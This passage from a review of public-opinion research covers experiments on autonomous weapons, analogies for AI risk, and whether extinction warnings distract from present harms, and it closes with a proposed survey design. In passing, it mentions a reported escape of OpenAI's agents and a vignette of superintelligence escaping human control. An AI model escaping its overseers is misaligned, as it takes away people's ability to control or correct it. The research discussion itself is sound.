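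Carpenter and Kevin Young also examined the influence of science fiction. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons, first asking half of them about science fiction films they had seen. In their summary for Good Authority, they report that these questions increased opposition only among people who had watched a great deal of science fiction. They think Americans are afraid of the weapons themselves, whatever campaigners call them.

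The name may still have been useful, because Carpenter thought it did affect press coverage. A survey experiment can't measure this benefit, since the researchers make sure everyone reads the text.

Human Rights Watch had also appealed to the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that refers to "the dictates of the public conscience", so opinion polls became evidence in a legal argument. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, found that support for autonomous weapons rose among Americans who were told that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience.

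Carpenter objected, in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), that Horowitz had described only circumstances that favoured the weapons and had not mentioned machines that malfunctioned or killed civilians. Carpenter also pointed out that among participants given no context, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them, much as in the 2013 survey. Horowitz answered that he already knew people were opposed and wanted to find out how firmly. His experiment shows that opposition can weaken, but not where opinion would settle after people had heard both sides. His participants were also not a representative sample.

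*Algorithmic Aversion?* tests arguments closer to those that diplomats use. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in a Nigerian village and chose between a drone that a human pilot controlled remotely and one that picked its own targets. Without information about accuracy, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when people read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. The odds rose another tenfold when the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake, which works out to about six people in ten choosing the autonomous one. Making the piloted drone much less accurate raised the odds little further. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not raise them.

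These results support Rosert and Sauer's warning against relying on distinction, at least for swaying public opinion. They are less encouraging for the argument the two preferred, human dignity. People who cared more about dignity were somewhat more likely to oppose the weapons, but the evidence was limited. The researchers measured this concern in a later survey and did not test a message about dignity, so a campaign based on it might do better. Accuracy cannot be people's only concern, because most still chose the human pilot when the two drones were equally accurate.

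### Testing messages about AI risk

Experiments have tested very few of the comparisons people make between AI and other things. In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies and descriptions for AI, including a brain, a tool, a weapon and a pollutant, and discussed what each implies for policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that the comparison with nuclear technology is especially common, and that scholars often use it for purposes that don't require the two to be alike.

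*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports two surveys on the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Both surveys used the full statement, so they cannot show how many people would have agreed without the mention of nuclear war.

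*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included a nuclear comparison, though its main subject was the wording used to describe AI. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read articles that described AI systems either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in mechanical ones. The wording had little or no effect on their opinions. Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, these readers were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

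The nuclear comparison was a small part of several pages, so it is impossible to tell whether it contributed to the change. But the result is consistent with Carpenter's findings on "killer robots". People seem to respond much more to what a text claims about a danger than to its vocabulary.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which dangers of AI people respond to. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, four at a time, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk came last.

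This method ranks messages against one another, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. The test also compared different subjects rather than different descriptions of the same danger. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public by appealing to everyday concerns. They argue that anti-nuclear campaigns succeeded because people could imagine nuclear war, having seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, lived through the bombing of other cities. This is relevant to grafting because advocates who compare AI to nuclear weapons are trying to draw on those memories, which are fading.

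Campaign consultants have reached similar conclusions from focus groups, without random assignment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, and leaving catastrophe until last. If Thibodeau and Boroditsky are right that a metaphor works only when it comes early, a comparison with nuclear weapons at the end of such a message would have no effect.

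In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on AI oversight, which it presented in several ways. In *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), it reports that government tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks had the least support, at 59%, while the most popular version reached 78%. The question about tests described a particular scheme, so people may have disliked the scheme rather than the mention of weapons. In the same poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, but even a much lower figure would leave little room for a comparison to win more support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranks AI well below war and unemployment as a problem. A comparison might be more useful if it made people care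 more about a rule they already favour, but few of these surveys measure that.

Experiments have studied pollution only in its ordinary sense. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment. The positive information reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies, which suggests that a company's claims about green technology can weaken a campaign about data centres. The experiment did not test whether people would accept the risk of catastrophe as a kind of pollution.

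Some of the most effective messages may not need a comparison. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that only one of the messages it tested appealed to both Green and Reform voters, who disagree about most things. That message presented AI regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied that people can worry about both. In September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, Lennard (2026) repeated the complaint in The Intercept. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* called such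 talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, have tested part of this complaint. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or promoted its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

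This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed supply of worry about AI. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't show what happens in institutions, which have limited money, staff and time. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence cannot spend that month on facial recognition. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

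Lennard's complaint is mainly about executives, so a survey of the public cannot test it. It holds only if companies gain from talk of extinction and regulators neglect other harms as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. For instance, investment in AI probably rose because of ChatGPT, and the fear of extinction may have followed from that. Lennard's own evidence also fits poorly with a strong version of the complaint. More than three years after the extinction statement, Lennard described mass opposition to data centres. The warnings may have slowed the growth of this opposition, but they did not prevent it.

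### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to test grafting directly by comparing responses to the same AI proposal with and without a link to an established prohibition. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. All participants would read the same account of how superintelligence might escape human control and the same proposal to forbid it until scientists agree that it is safe. One group would read nothing more. Four other groups would each read a different short passage, all of equal length, likening the proposal to the ban on biological weapons, the ban on experiments without consent, the ban on human cloning, or the rules on pollution.

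A sixth group would read a comparison with something equally frightening that no rule prohibits, such as an asteroid strike. Without this group, researchers could not tell whether a comparison with biological weapons persuaded people because they accept the ban on those weapons or because they fear germs.

Researchers should measure more than support for the proposal. They should ask whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe or critics should have to prove that they are dangerous, since shifting that burden is a large part of a graft's purpose. They should also ask whether people would prefer a ban, a licence or a charge. If the crime experiments are a guide, readers of the pollution passage would lean towards charges, so the comparison would work against anyone using it to argue for a ban.

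If grafting works by transferring an old norm's authority to a new one, the comparison should work best on people who hold the old norm most firmly. This pattern would not be expected if the comparison worked only through fear. Researchers could measure how firmly participants hold the old norm a week or two before the experiment, so that the questions don't reveal its purpose. After answering the main survey, all participants would read an opponent's reply, for instance that nobody builds AI in order to kill, and then answer again. Another survey a month later would show whether any effect had lasted.

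To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each, or nearly 10,000 across all six. Hoes and Gilardi's sample was about that size. Officials would be much harder to recruit, but even a few hundred legislative staff or diplomats would help, since they would have to write the rule.
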